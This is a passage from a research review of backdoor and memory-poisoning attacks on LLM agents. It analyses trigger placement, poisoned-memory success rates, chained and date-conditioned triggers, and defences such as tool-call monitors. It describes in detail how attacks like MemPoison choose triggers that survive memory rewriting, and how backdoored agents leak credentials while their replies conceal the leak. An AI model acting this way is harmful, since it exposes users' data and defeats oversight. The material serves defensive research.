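Such second jumps were rare. With 70 poisoned examples for each link, 80 of 100 factorial questions ended in reasoning about Fibonacci numbers, and only 3 went on to Lucas numbers. When the Fibonacci problem was in the question, the model jumped to Lucas numbers 79 times out of 100. So the same problem was a far weaker trigger in the reasoning than in the request. The training data may explain much of this difference. Each poisoned example ended with a complete solution to the second problem, so it also taught the model to stay on that problem after a jump.

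The poison also affected answers much less than reasoning. The reasoning ended on the wrong problem for 63.75% of all test questions, but the answer was about the wrong problem for only 14%. Sometimes the model detected the contradiction and reasoned back to the original question. More often it ignored the poisoned reasoning and answered the original question. Foerster and colleagues point out that the clean answers in their training examples may have taught the model to ignore the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models resist attacks that also poison the answers.

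### How much of the evidence comes from agents

The evidence for reasoning-step triggers comes almost entirely from question answering.

| Attack | Trigger location | Role of the reasoning | Where the association is | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-Attack | Request | Place of harm, with the actions | Weights | Tool-using agents |
| BadChain | Request | Link | Example prompts | Questions, later also agents |
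| Plan-of-Thought backdoor | Request | Link | System prompt | Tool-using agents |
| DarkMind | Mostly the model's reasoning | Trigger | Chatbot's instructions | Questions and one code-writing task |
| Foerster and colleagues | Request, then reasoning | Link and trigger | Weights | Maths and coding questions |

Code writing is the task in DarkMind that most resembles an agent's work. When words such as "secure" or "bank" appeared in the model's reasoning, the backdoor replaced a secure random-number function with an insecure one, and its TSR was 98%. But the test prompts asked for secure random numbers, so a trigger word may often have been in the request already.

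*Thought-Transfer* (2026) points out another limit of BadChain and DarkMind. Both require the attacker to control the prompts, examples or system instructions at run time, so someone who poisons only the training data cannot use either.

Feng and colleagues ran the missing tests of BadChain on agents, using newer models. The results vary widely by task, even for a single model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ASR was 1% in coding, 14% in simulated driving, 17% in question answering and 97% in web shopping. In web shopping, the attack almost always worked on two of the four models and never on the other two. In driving, it worked more than 92% of the time on each of the five open models.

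Newer tests don't support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more normal coding tasks than GPT-4o mini (76% against 59%), yet BadChain worked on it only 1% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o mini.

Results from question answering could overstate or understate the danger to agents. An agent writes many thoughts in one run, which gives a reasoning-step trigger more chances to appear. It may also act before it corrects itself. Foerster and colleagues' model could return to the right problem before giving its answer, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't undo the loss by reasoning better afterwards. But nobody has shown in these experiments that a word in an agent's own thought can reliably trigger a harmful tool call.

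The names of attacks again don't reliably show where the trigger is. *Rethinking Reasoning* sorts attacks by how the attacker manipulates the reasoning. It puts DarkMind in the same "passive" group as Yang and colleagues' agent backdoors, whose triggers are in requests and search results.

### What visible reasoning can leave out

Reading an agent's thoughts seems a natural way to find a backdoor, but a thought is only one of the things an action depends on. Separating the thought `t_i` from the action `a_i` makes this clear:

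```
a_i ~ π(a_i | q, h_i, t_i)
```

The action can depend directly on the request `q` or the history `h_i`, whatever the thought contains. Training makes a thought's text probable in its context, but does not ensure that the text describes the computation that produces the action.

Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues hid problematic hints in prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hints out of its written reasoning 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 81%, even when the hints influenced the result. A backdoor trigger could likewise influence an action without being mentioned in the reasoning. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites backdoors that produce the attacker's output after reasoning that looks benign.

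Poisoned reasoning can also look almost normal. In one version of DarkMind, the hidden instructions told the model to keep its altered reasoning close to a clean version. With o1, the altered and clean versions had an average similarity of 99.6% on a standard measure of meaning. A single changed number can ruin a calculation while barely affecting such a score. Some models leave no reasoning text to read because they reason in continuous vectors instead of words. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) deals with backdoors in these models.

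A reviewer can also make the reverse error. Someone who read only the reasoning in Foerster and colleagues' experiment would have greatly overestimated the number of wrong answers. Checking that the thought matches the action doesn't catch every backdoor either, because a backdoored agent can pass by openly stating that it will use Translate_v3 and then using it.

This also makes the trigger harder to locate. If a word appears in a thought just before the payload, it may be the trigger, or something in the request may have caused both the word and the payload. To find out, a researcher can stop the run after the thought, replace only that word and let the agent continue. If the payload disappears, the word mattered, but if it still occurs, the trigger is probably somewhere else.

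## Triggers that act through poisoned memory

An agent can have a backdoor even if its weights and system prompt are clean, because the link between trigger and payload can be in its long-term memory, the records it keeps between sessions. Suppose hospital staff share an agent, and its memory contains a false record that patient A's data is now in patient B's file. The agent works normally until someone asks for patient A's prescriptions. It then finds the record, treats it as past experience and returns patient B's prescriptions.

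### Three stages

The attack can work only if the malicious record gets into the store. Some agents save every finished task, while others use a language model to select and rewrite what seems worth keeping.

The agent then has to retrieve the poisoned record. Most systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent compares the current request or observation with its records and adds the few closest ones to the language model's input. Finally, the language model has to follow the poisoned record.

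The chance that a triggered request leads to the payload is therefore:

```
P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(followed | retrieved)
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent stores the record with probability 0.9, retrieves it with probability 0.8 and follows it with probability 0.7. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

The last two factors apply to requests that contain the trigger. For other requests, the same product gives the false trigger rate. If the agent retrieved the record for 1% of those requests and the other factors stayed the same, the payload would occur in about 0.6% of them.

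The record only has to be stored once, and each triggered request is another chance for it to produce the payload. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one payload in three such requests is 0.9 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 82%.

Each factor has to be conditional on the stage before it, because the stages interfere with one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this interference with four attacks on four memory systems. Changes that made the malicious text easier to retrieve lowered its chance of surviving the writing stage from 59.4% to 47.3%. Writing also reduced the retrieval rate, from 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store to 77.9% after the memory system had processed it. Multiplying a storage rate from one experiment by a retrieval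 rate from another can therefore overstate the danger.

### AgentPoison: writing to the store directly

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write a few records into the store, so the first factor is 1. The trigger is a short phrase that appears in both the user's request and the poisoned records. The researchers chose the phrase so that the embedding model would place any request containing it close to the poisoned records and far from ordinary requests. This required access to an embedding model, but phrases chosen with one model often worked on others.

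The experiments tested three agents with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A driving agent had 23,000 past experiences and 20 poisoned records in memory. The attack aimed to trigger an action such as a sudden stop. A healthcare agent had 700 experiences and 2 poisoned records. The third agent answered questions using a collection of 10,000 Wikipedia passages rather than a memory of its own work.

On average, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 81.2% of triggered runs. In those runs, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all triggered runs. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of final harm.

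These rates are not the factors in the formula, since 0.812 × 0.594 is 0.48. One reason is that the retrieval rate excludes runs in which only some of the retrieved records were poisoned, and those runs can also end in harm. Harm can also occur when the agent doesn't choose the attacker's action. In one test of the healthcare agent with Llama 3, retrieval succeeded every time and the agent chose the attacker's action in 21.5% of runs, yet 65.6% of runs ended in harm. The agent answered only 37.7% of ordinary requests correctly before the attack, so its normal mistakes may explain some of the difference.

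On requests without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by 0.74 points on average. This suggests that the records rarely interfered with those requests, but this drop isn't a false trigger rate, because Chen and colleagues did not count how often the payload occurred.

### MINJA: an ordinary user of a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker can access the agent's memory directly. In its attack, called MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers, but who must share a memory with the victim.

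The trigger is a term that the victim will use anyway, such as a patient's ID or a product name. The attacker sends requests that contain this term and text that leads the agent to write false reasoning itself. Over several requests, the attacker shortens the added text until it is gone. The agent's memory then contains ordinary-looking requests paired with false reasoning, and the agent retrieves these pairs as examples when the victim asks something similar.

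Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a question-answering agent, and a healthcare agent on two hospital databases, mostly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the malicious record, and 76.8% of the victim's requests led to the malicious reasoning. The 76.8% already covers all three stages of the attack, so multiplying the two figures would count storage twice. They don't report retrieval separately.

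The success rate was 57.0% when the attacker swapped patients in one hospital database, 90.0% when the attacker swapped medicines in the other, and 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. On requests without the trigger term, average accuracy fell by less than 2 points in healthcare and shopping but by 10 points in question answering. Dong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to poisoned records crowding out useful examples.

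In these tests, the healthcare agent started with four records in memory and the other two agents with none. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary requests mixed in with the attack from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the attack's success rate on the shopping agent hardly changed.

A fuller memory also weakened the attacks in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that tracks malicious instructions from a tool result through each of five memory systems. After about 50 ordinary conversations had filled the memory, the agents retrieved the malicious instructions in 5–44% of later tasks and carried them out in at most 5.3%. With one memory system, though, the agents still carried them out at least once in 45% of the runs, each of which contained many tasks.

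### MemPoison: memories that select and rewrite

AgentPoison and MINJA both rely on the memory store keeping a record roughly as written. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison* that newer memory systems break this assumption. The language model that extracts facts from a conversation may drop the trigger as noise, store it separately from the payload, or reword it so that a later request no longer matches it.

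The attacker can either talk to an agent that shares its memory among users or place text in a page or document that the victim's agent will read. The attacker also needs a local embedding model to choose the trigger. The attacker writes the trigger and payload as one connected statement so that the memory system keeps them together. The trigger resembles a name because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

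The researchers tested personal, medical and financial agents with three selective memory systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. Each memory held 2,000 ordinary records, and the attacker planted one poisoned record through a single message. Across the nine combinations of agent and memory system, the memory system stored the trigger and payload together in 91–100% of attempts. The poisoned record was the top search result for 79–98% of triggered requests, and 77–95% of triggered requests ended with the attacker's answer.

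These rates seem to be cumulative. For the personal agent with LangMem they are 91%, 90% and 83%, so the agent retrieved the record almost every time the memory system had stored it, and followed it in about 92% of those retrievals. Multiplying the three rates would give 68%, well below the measured success rate of 83%.

They also reran the two older attacks. The table gives end-to-end success, with ranges across the three agents.

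| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison's drop fits the explanation well, since the attack did much better when the store kept text unchanged. MINJA did poorly even with unchanged text, probably because this test was harder than the original. Dong and colleagues sent 10 or 15 malicious requests to an almost empty memory, while in this test a single record had to compete with 2,000 others.

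In a further control, the attacker planted the payload without a trigger. The memory systems stored it in at least 87% of attempts, but it was never the top result for a triggered request. On questions without the trigger, agents with Mem0 answered 89–96% correctly after the attack, compared with 91–94% before it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, through its normal chat interface. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's rate was low mainly because it stored only 20% of the poisoned messages. When Mem0 wrote to memory and Claude only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. A model may therefore not save a suspicious claim but still use the same kind of claim once it is in memory.

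The Hermes test gives no results for requests without the trigger. This omission matters because Hermes doesn't search its memory for each request. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), it copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the poisoned record is in the model's input whether or not the trigger is present. Only the record's wording can keep it dormant. The trigger therefore has to act on the third factor instead of the second.

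### MemVenom: a visual trigger on a web page

In the three attacks described so far, the trigger is usually in the request. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put it in an observation. They studied web agents that work from screenshots and search a memory containing both text and images. The trigger is a small visual pattern on the page. When it appears in a screenshot, the agent retrieves a poisoned image with the same pattern.

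The memory is a graph that links related records. When the agent retrieves the image, it also retrieves two linked records, one with the attacker's goal and one that pushes the agent to put its memory ahead of the user's request. The attacker can change the goal by replacing one record, without changing the trigger. As in AgentPoison, the attacker adds the records directly, but does so before deployment, and doesn't need access to the agent's model.

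The researchers define their rates so that they multiply correctly. If `R` means that the agent retrieves a malicious record and `A` that it carries out the attacker's goal, then:

```
P(R and A) = P(R) × P(A | R)
```

The tests covered three web agents (SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and a ReAct-style agent), each with four models and four kinds of payload: a visit to a decoy page, a data leak, a money transfer and a file deletion. All of them ran on harmless test pages.

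Retrieval succeeded in more than 90% of cases in 47 of the 48 combinations. How often the agents followed a retrieved record varied much more, from 29% to 100%. With GPT-5.4, SeeAct retrieved the record in 97.3% of the money-transfer tests but made the transfer in only 29.4% of those, for an end-to-end rate of 28.6%. The same agent and model had an end-to-end rate of 92.7% for the data leak, although the retrieval rates for the two attacks were almost the same.

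Without the visual trigger, the agents rarely retrieved the malicious records. The evidence that poisoning leaves normal task success unchanged is weaker. The published scores are nearly all multiples of 1/17, so each was probably measured on 17 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate side effect. SeeAct completed 11.8–17.6% of its tasks before poisoning and 5.9–11.8% after, while LiteWebAgent did better after poisoning in three of four comparisons.

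The next table puts the four attacks side by side, as far as their measurements allow.

| Attack | Stored | Retrieved | Followed once retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Assumed | 81% (all retrieved records poisoned) | 59% | 63% |
| MINJA | 98% of attempts | Not reported | Not reported | 77% |
| MemPoison, selective memories | 91–100% | 79–98% | About 92–100% | 77–95% |
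| MemVenom | Assumed | 54–100% | 29–100% | 23–99% |

### Which factor each defence lowers

A defence can work at any of the three stages. In the invented example, a filter that cut the chance of storage from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the attack's success from 0.50 to about 0.17. Making the model a third as likely to follow the record would have the same effect on one request, but the record would stay in memory and could still affect the next request.

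An agent's design can matter as much as a separate filter. Dash and colleagues compared Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, using the same language model for both. Hermes saved the malicious content in 67% of attempts and OpenClaw in 34%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw saves less, and it reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

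A second paper called *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), compares defences most directly. One of its three attack types uses dormant records, which do harm only in a particular later situation. An example is a rule to send an outsider a copy of the end-of-month financial report. Without a defence, such records corrupted an average of 77% of the triggered answers across ten models.

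| Defence | Factor it mainly lowers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check before writing | Stored | Dormant records: 77% to 28% (Gao and colleagues) |
| Filter for unusual text before writing | Stored | MemPoison attack: 88% with a loose filter, 40% with a strict one (Wang, Yang and colleagues) |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources | Retrieved | Dormant records: 77% to 72% (Gao and colleagues) |
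| Fixed safety rules | Followed | MemVenom on SeeAct: 94% to 78% (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) |
| Guardrail model | Followed | MemVenom on SeeAct: 94% to 76% (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) |

The consistency check did better against false statements that were plainly harmful when the agent stored them, cutting corrupted answers from 45% to 5%. A dormant rule is harder to reject because it can look like a legitimate instruction. The strict filter for unusual text also removes ordinary records. Accuracy on normal questions was 71% with the strict filter and 86% with the loose one.

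Rewording requests and records can lower both of the first two factors, by damaging the trigger in storage or breaking the match at retrieval. Rewording almost eliminated AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77–89% of the time.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) targets the third factor by basing a record's authority to act on where the record came from. The paper reports that no attacks succeeded against this defence across eight models. Existing defences failed in up to 68% of cases when the attacker disguised a record's origin, for example by getting the agent to summarise the malicious text in its own words.

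### Is poisoned memory a backdoor?

Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack even though it involves no training. Like a backdoor in a model's weights, the planted records stay dormant until the trigger appears. Wang, Yang and colleagues also describe their attack as planting backdoors in an agent's memory.

The case against calling memory poisoning a backdoor starts from the fact that it involves no training. Dong and colleagues point out that conventional backdoor attacks poison a model's training data, whereas memory records only serve as examples while the agent is running, so conventional attacks do not apply to memory. However, they describe AgentPoison as an extension of an earlier backdoor attack that poisoned the examples in a model's prompt, and they don't deny that it is a backdoor.

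Poisoned memory also seems easier to repair than a backdoor in a model's weights, because a memory record is text that someone can find and remove, whereas a developer can't delete a single association from the weights. Gao and colleagues took triggered requests whose answers a dormant record had corrupted and ran them again without that record. The answer became clean in 92.2% of cases.

However, deletion works only if it removes every copy. In *MemoryDojo*, agents that acted on malicious content sometimes wrote it back into memory as part of a new record. With the most effective attack texts, 37–63% of the retrievals that returned malicious content included these later copies, which would have remained after the original record was deleted. The benchmark's attacks don't depend on a special trigger phrase, but an agent could copy a record containing one in the same way.

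How easily an attack can be deleted is also a poor test of whether it is a backdoor. BadChain calls its attack a backdoor even though replacing the prompt removes the poisoned examples.

It is useful to call poisoned memory a backdoor only if the agent still handles the same kind of task properly without the trigger. Dormancy is not enough, because all memory is conditional. An agent consults a false note about a server's new address only when it needs the server, so a test based on dormancy would count every lie in its memory as a backdoor. The financial-report rule is a backdoor because the agent still sends other reports normally, whereas the false address is misinformation because the agent gets it wrong every time. MINJA is a borderline case. Its record is a false claim about one patient, which resembles misinformation, but the agent still handles the same request correctly for every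 other patient.

By this test, all four attacks plant a backdoor in the agent rather than the model. Retraining or replacing the model would therefore leave the poisoned record in place. A new model may well follow that record, since MemPoison worked with all seven models that Wang, Yang and colleagues paired with Mem0, at rates of 82–95%.

### Recording the trigger and the association separately

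The phrase "memory backdoor" describes where the association is, and the trigger is usually somewhere else.

| Attack | Trigger | Trigger location | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Chosen phrase | Request | Attacker, through the user's request |
| MINJA | Patient ID, product or other term | Request | Victim, without knowing it |
| MemPoison | Invented name | Request, or a page the agent reads | Attacker or user |
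| MemVenom | Visual pattern | Screenshot | Whoever controls the page |

In every row, the association is stored in memory. The retrieved record can be mistaken for the trigger in a trace, because it may appear just before the first malicious thought. To check, a tester can keep the memory store fixed and change only the request or the page. If the agent then stops retrieving the record, or retrieves it but doesn't act on it, the trigger was in the part that changed.

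A trigger is located in memory only if the activating word or condition first appears in a retrieved record. For example, a model with a backdoor in its weights could react to a phrase in an old note. Deleting the note would remove one source of the trigger but leave the backdoor intact.

The delay runs from the trigger step to the payload step, so it excludes the time between planting the record and using it. An attacker may plant a record months before anyone mentions patient A, but if the agent retrieves it before its first thought and follows it at once, the trigger step is 0, the payload step is 1 and the delay is 1. MemVenom's agents search their memory at every step, so the trigger step can be later. If the visual pattern first appears in the screenshot returned at step 3, the payload can begin at step 4.

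The record of the backdoor should also state which memory store the tester used, because an empty store sets the first factor to zero and would hide all four backdoors.

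## When the harm begins: delays, chains and date conditions

The delay is the number of steps between trigger and payload, regardless of why those steps occur. The file-deletion backdoor has a delay of 3 because the agent has to reach the right directory first. Another backdoor could have the same delay because it needs several triggers, and a tester would have to look for it differently.

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most attacks and defences assume a backdoor misbehaves as soon as its trigger appears. They call this the "immediacy assumption". A detector that compares a model's output with and without a suspicious word finds nothing if the word has no effect yet.

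| Timing | What the payload waits for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing beyond the trigger | "Sneakers" in the request changes the first search |
| Suitable step | A point in the task where the harmful action is possible | The agent deletes files once it reaches the directory |
| Ordered triggers | Several triggers in a fixed sequence | Three triggers lead a shopping agent to an expensive purchase |
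| Date or deployment condition | A year, a place or another fact about where the agent runs | A coding agent leaks credentials in 2026 |
| Repeated or growing | More turns of conversation, or a count of earlier triggers | An assistant leaks more data in each turn |

These kinds can overlap. Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal, for example, starts its leak immediately and then repeats it.

A payload can wait for a suitable step because the trigger stays in the agent's context in the meantime.

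### A chain of three triggers

In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that needs three triggers in order. The attacker trains a shopping agent for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and offers it to the public. The attacker wants the agent to buy the most expensive product.

The first trigger is a rare string in the request. The other two are pieces of text on pages along the attacker's route through the shop, so each malicious action brings up the page with the next trigger. The condition for the `k`-th malicious action is:

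```
C_k(t):   tr_k ∈ o_t   and   T_seen = {tr_1, …, tr_(k−1)}
```

Here `tr_k` is the `k`-th trigger, and `o_t` is the text the agent has just received when it chooses action `t`. That text is the request for the first trigger and the previous step's observation for later ones. `T_seen` is the set of triggers that the agent has already met and acted on correctly. A trigger enters this set only after its own condition has held, so the second trigger cannot enter before the first.

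The condition determines which of three policies the agent follows:

```
π_mal,k      if C_k(t) holds for some k
π_rollback   if no C_k(t) holds but a trigger has appeared
π_benign     if no trigger has appeared
```

A single model can follow three policies. Under the benign policy, it does the user's task. Under the malicious policy, it takes the next action in the attacker's chain. Under the rollback policy, it goes back and abandons the chain.

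Each mode has its own training examples. Clean examples come from expert shopping traces, which the researchers cut into parts so that the agent practises the right action at every step. Valid examples show a correct chain followed by the malicious action. In interrupted examples, the chain is correct so far but the next trigger is missing. In out-of-order examples, a later trigger appears but an earlier one is missing. The agent learns to roll back in both cases.

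The interrupted and out-of-order examples train the agent to react only to the full sequence of three triggers. An agent trained only on the valid examples could learn to react to the third trigger alone, because that trigger never appears there without the other two.

Chain-of-Trigger is not a delayed backdoor under the counting rule for delay, because the first malicious action comes at step 1, straight after the trigger in the request, and each later trigger also has a delay of 1. The chain controls whether the attack continues as far as the purchase. A backdoor that behaved normally until all three triggers had appeared would be harder to notice.

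### Results at each step

Qiu and colleagues used 393 test traces to measure the attack success rate (ASR) with the full chain and the false trigger rate with no triggers or only part of the chain. They also measured a correction rate, the share of runs with a broken chain in which the agent rolled back. Step 1 has no correction rate because there is no chain to break yet.

| Model | ASR at steps 1, 2, 3 | False trigger rate at steps 1, 2, 3 | Correction rate at steps 2, 3 |
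|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 1% | 100%, 99% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99%, 98%, 95% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 95%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The researchers arranged the test data by step, which suggests that each test started from a prepared history. If so, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the three rates, or about 92% for Llama 3.1.

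When the first and third triggers were present but the second was missing, Llama rolled back in 57% of cases and took the malicious action in none, so its lower correction rate doesn't mean that it carried out the attack. The three measures don't describe what it did in the other 43%.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only vision-language model tested, a summary gives an attack success rate of 100% at step 3, but the detailed breakdown gives 75%. The summary row has the same figures as AgentLM-7B's, so it may be a copying error, and 75% is the safer figure to use.

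Two further versions of the attack used AgentLM-7B. In one, the first trigger was another rare string and the goal was a product in a certain price range. The agent took the third malicious action 20% of the time when the first two triggers were present but the third was missing. In the other version, the first trigger was the word "exactly" and the goal was a particular brand. This version had no false triggers. A common word can evidently start a precise chain, but these results don't show that common words work better, because the goals also differed. However, a user who happened to write "exactly" would set off the first malicious action.

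### Why the backdoored agent also got better at shopping

Qiu and colleagues compared each original model with one version fine-tuned on clean traces and another with a backdoor. They also disturbed the shop by returning a blank first result or by randomly replacing results with a probability of 30%. The table gives the share of tasks completed by the original, clean and backdoored versions, in that order.

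| Model | Undisturbed shop | Blank first result | Random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38%, 56%, 68% | 0%, 59%, 61% | 26%, 39%, 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80%, 78%, 80% | 0%, 55%, 78% | 58%, 55%, 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0%, 6%, 3% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 4%, 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1%, 18%, 10% | 1%, 22%, 10% | 1%, 8%, 7% |

The backdoored version beat the clean one only for the two models already trained in WebShop. For AgentLM-7B, the gain on undisturbed tasks is too large for a lucky choice of tasks to explain. Of 200 tasks, 28 were completed only by the backdoored agent and 4 only by the clean agent. For Llama and Qwen3, clean traces alone worked as well or better.

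With random results, the backdoored AgentLM-7B's gain over the clean version came almost entirely from runs where no random result occurred, so it mostly doesn't reflect better handling of them. In runs where one did occur, the backdoored model completed 1.8% of tasks and the clean version none. AgentEvol-7B gives better evidence of recovery, since its backdoored version completed 8.8% of tasks in such runs and its clean version none.

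Qiu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, which exposes the agent to an unpredictable environment. The benefit most likely comes from the interrupted and out-of-order examples, in which the agent is on a page that doesn't fit what it was doing and then sensibly retreats. Expert traces contain few mistakes, so an agent trained only on them gets little practice in recovering from mistakes.

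A developer could write such rollback examples without planting a backdoor, by pairing unexpected pages with the action of going back. The experiment has no control agent trained on clean traces and rollback examples but no malicious actions. Such an agent might do just as well as the backdoored one, so there is no reason yet to credit the backdoor itself with the improvement.

### Why single-step tests miss a chain

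Suppose a tester has saved two pages from a run that went wrong, one containing the second trigger and the other containing the third. The tester shows the agent each page in a new session, after giving it an ordinary request. Both times the agent goes back and continues with the task, so the tester concludes that the pages are harmless.

The results for AgentLM-7B match this example. The model took the malicious action in every test with all three triggers in order, but in none with the second trigger alone, 4% with the third alone and 1% with the second and third together.

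A tester who knew the rare string could type it and see the first malicious action. But in this shop that action is a search, and one odd search doesn't look like an attack. To find the chain, the tester has to keep the original request, the pages and the agent's actions together in one run. The number of combinations to try also grows with every trigger in the chain.

### A leak that begins in a certain year

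In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to leak the user's credentials when the system message gives the year as 2026. As in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, the user does nothing unusual to activate the backdoor.

The date is in the agent's input from step 0, and the leak occurs with its first tool call, so the delay is 1. But an agent installed in 2025 could work normally for months before the first leak. Describing the timing of such a backdoor therefore requires a calendar date as well as step numbers.

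The researchers made six backdoored agents from two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each agent 1,000 requests dated 2026 and the same requests dated to earlier years. The agents leaked credentials in 99.6–99.9% of the 2026 conversations and in at most 0.6% of the others. In 95–97% of the leaks, the agent also made the tool call the user's task required.

When the backdoored agents always chose the most likely next word, none of their replies to the user mentioned the leak. The original model mentioned it in more than 90% of replies when the researchers put the same tool call and result in its history. The researchers had trained the backdoored agents on poisoned conversations with replies copied unchanged from clean ones, so those replies never referred to the extra call.

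All the poisoned examples were dated 2026, and all the clean ones had earlier dates. The agents may have learned to leak only in 2026 or from 2026 onwards, and the tests don't distinguish the two. This matters to a defender because the backdoor would expire after 2026 only under the first rule.

In 161 further training runs with the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. The backdoor became common at about 1,000 examples and above. By contrast, 100 examples were enough to backdoor Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent.

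Clean examples kept the leak tied to the date. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests with earlier dates. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely.

A backdoor's trigger can be a place as well as a date. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* includes city and IP-address triggers, which can make a backdoor active from the first step for some users and leave it dormant for everyone else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds tool names and sets of permissions to the possible conditions, so a model that passes its tests in a chat window may still misbehave in other software.

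### The checks that caught the leak

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four checks, three of which worked.

| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every leak and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Very random sampling on requests with earlier dates | The weights and a way to recognise the leak | Backdoored agents leaked in 2–4% of tests, clean agents in none |
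| Comparison of the weights with the original model | The original model and a clean agent trained in the same way | The weights had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as in the clean agent |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | Benchmark scores and a clean agent | No reliable difference |

In the monitor, a small classifier rates each call, and a language model then reads the conversation behind the most suspicious calls to check whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone also caught every leak, but it flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The monitor works even if the trigger is unknown, but it can act only when the agent attempts the leak.

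Testers can find the backdoor before the date arrives by randomly sampling the agent's outputs at a high temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. When it is high, the leak depends less on the year, and the agent occasionally makes the malicious call in the wrong year. An agent that never saw the call in training would not make it.

These results all concern one payload. Every malicious call in the monitor's test contained the same command, so the 100% detection rate measures how consistently the monitor recognised that command in different conversations. The sampling test searched for text that the researchers already knew. The weight comparison works only if the publisher is honest about how they trained the agent, because the defender has to repeat that training without the poison.

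Benchmarks failed because they average over ordinary use, in which the date condition isn't met.

### Harm that repeats or grows over turns

A conversation can contain several requests, each with its own run, so a backdoor may need a turn number as well as a step number. In Back-Reveal, the attacker's server tracks which personal details it has received and returns text that steers the conversation towards the missing ones. Zhang and Pei argue that this can draw out more than a single leak could, because the user reveals information gradually. The success rate for one turn therefore doesn't measure the total loss.

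In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the trigger is the turn number. The payload occurs in turns the attacker picked, whatever the user writes. A test with one question per conversation can find such a backdoor only if the attacker picked the first turn.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a two-turn attack. An innocent question leads the model to write the trigger word in its answer, which contains nothing harmful for an output filter to block. In a later turn, the word is part of the conversation history and switches off the model's safety behaviour. Searching the user's messages would not find the trigger because the user never wrote it.

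Other backdoors activate only after the trigger has appeared a certain number of times. Ding and colleagues added a small module to text classifiers to count the trigger's appearances. The classifiers behaved normally until the count passed a threshold. After that, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean text stayed above 94%. Their example is a financial chatbot that answers a common question about a stock honestly 10,000 times and then recommends a fraudulent purchase.

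Ding and colleagues argue that delay makes everyday words usable as triggers, because their early appearances do no harm. Their experiments used only rare words, however, so they did not test this claim. The count of trigger appearances also has to persist between sessions. A tester who loads a fresh copy of the system for each test could keep resetting the count and never reach the threshold.

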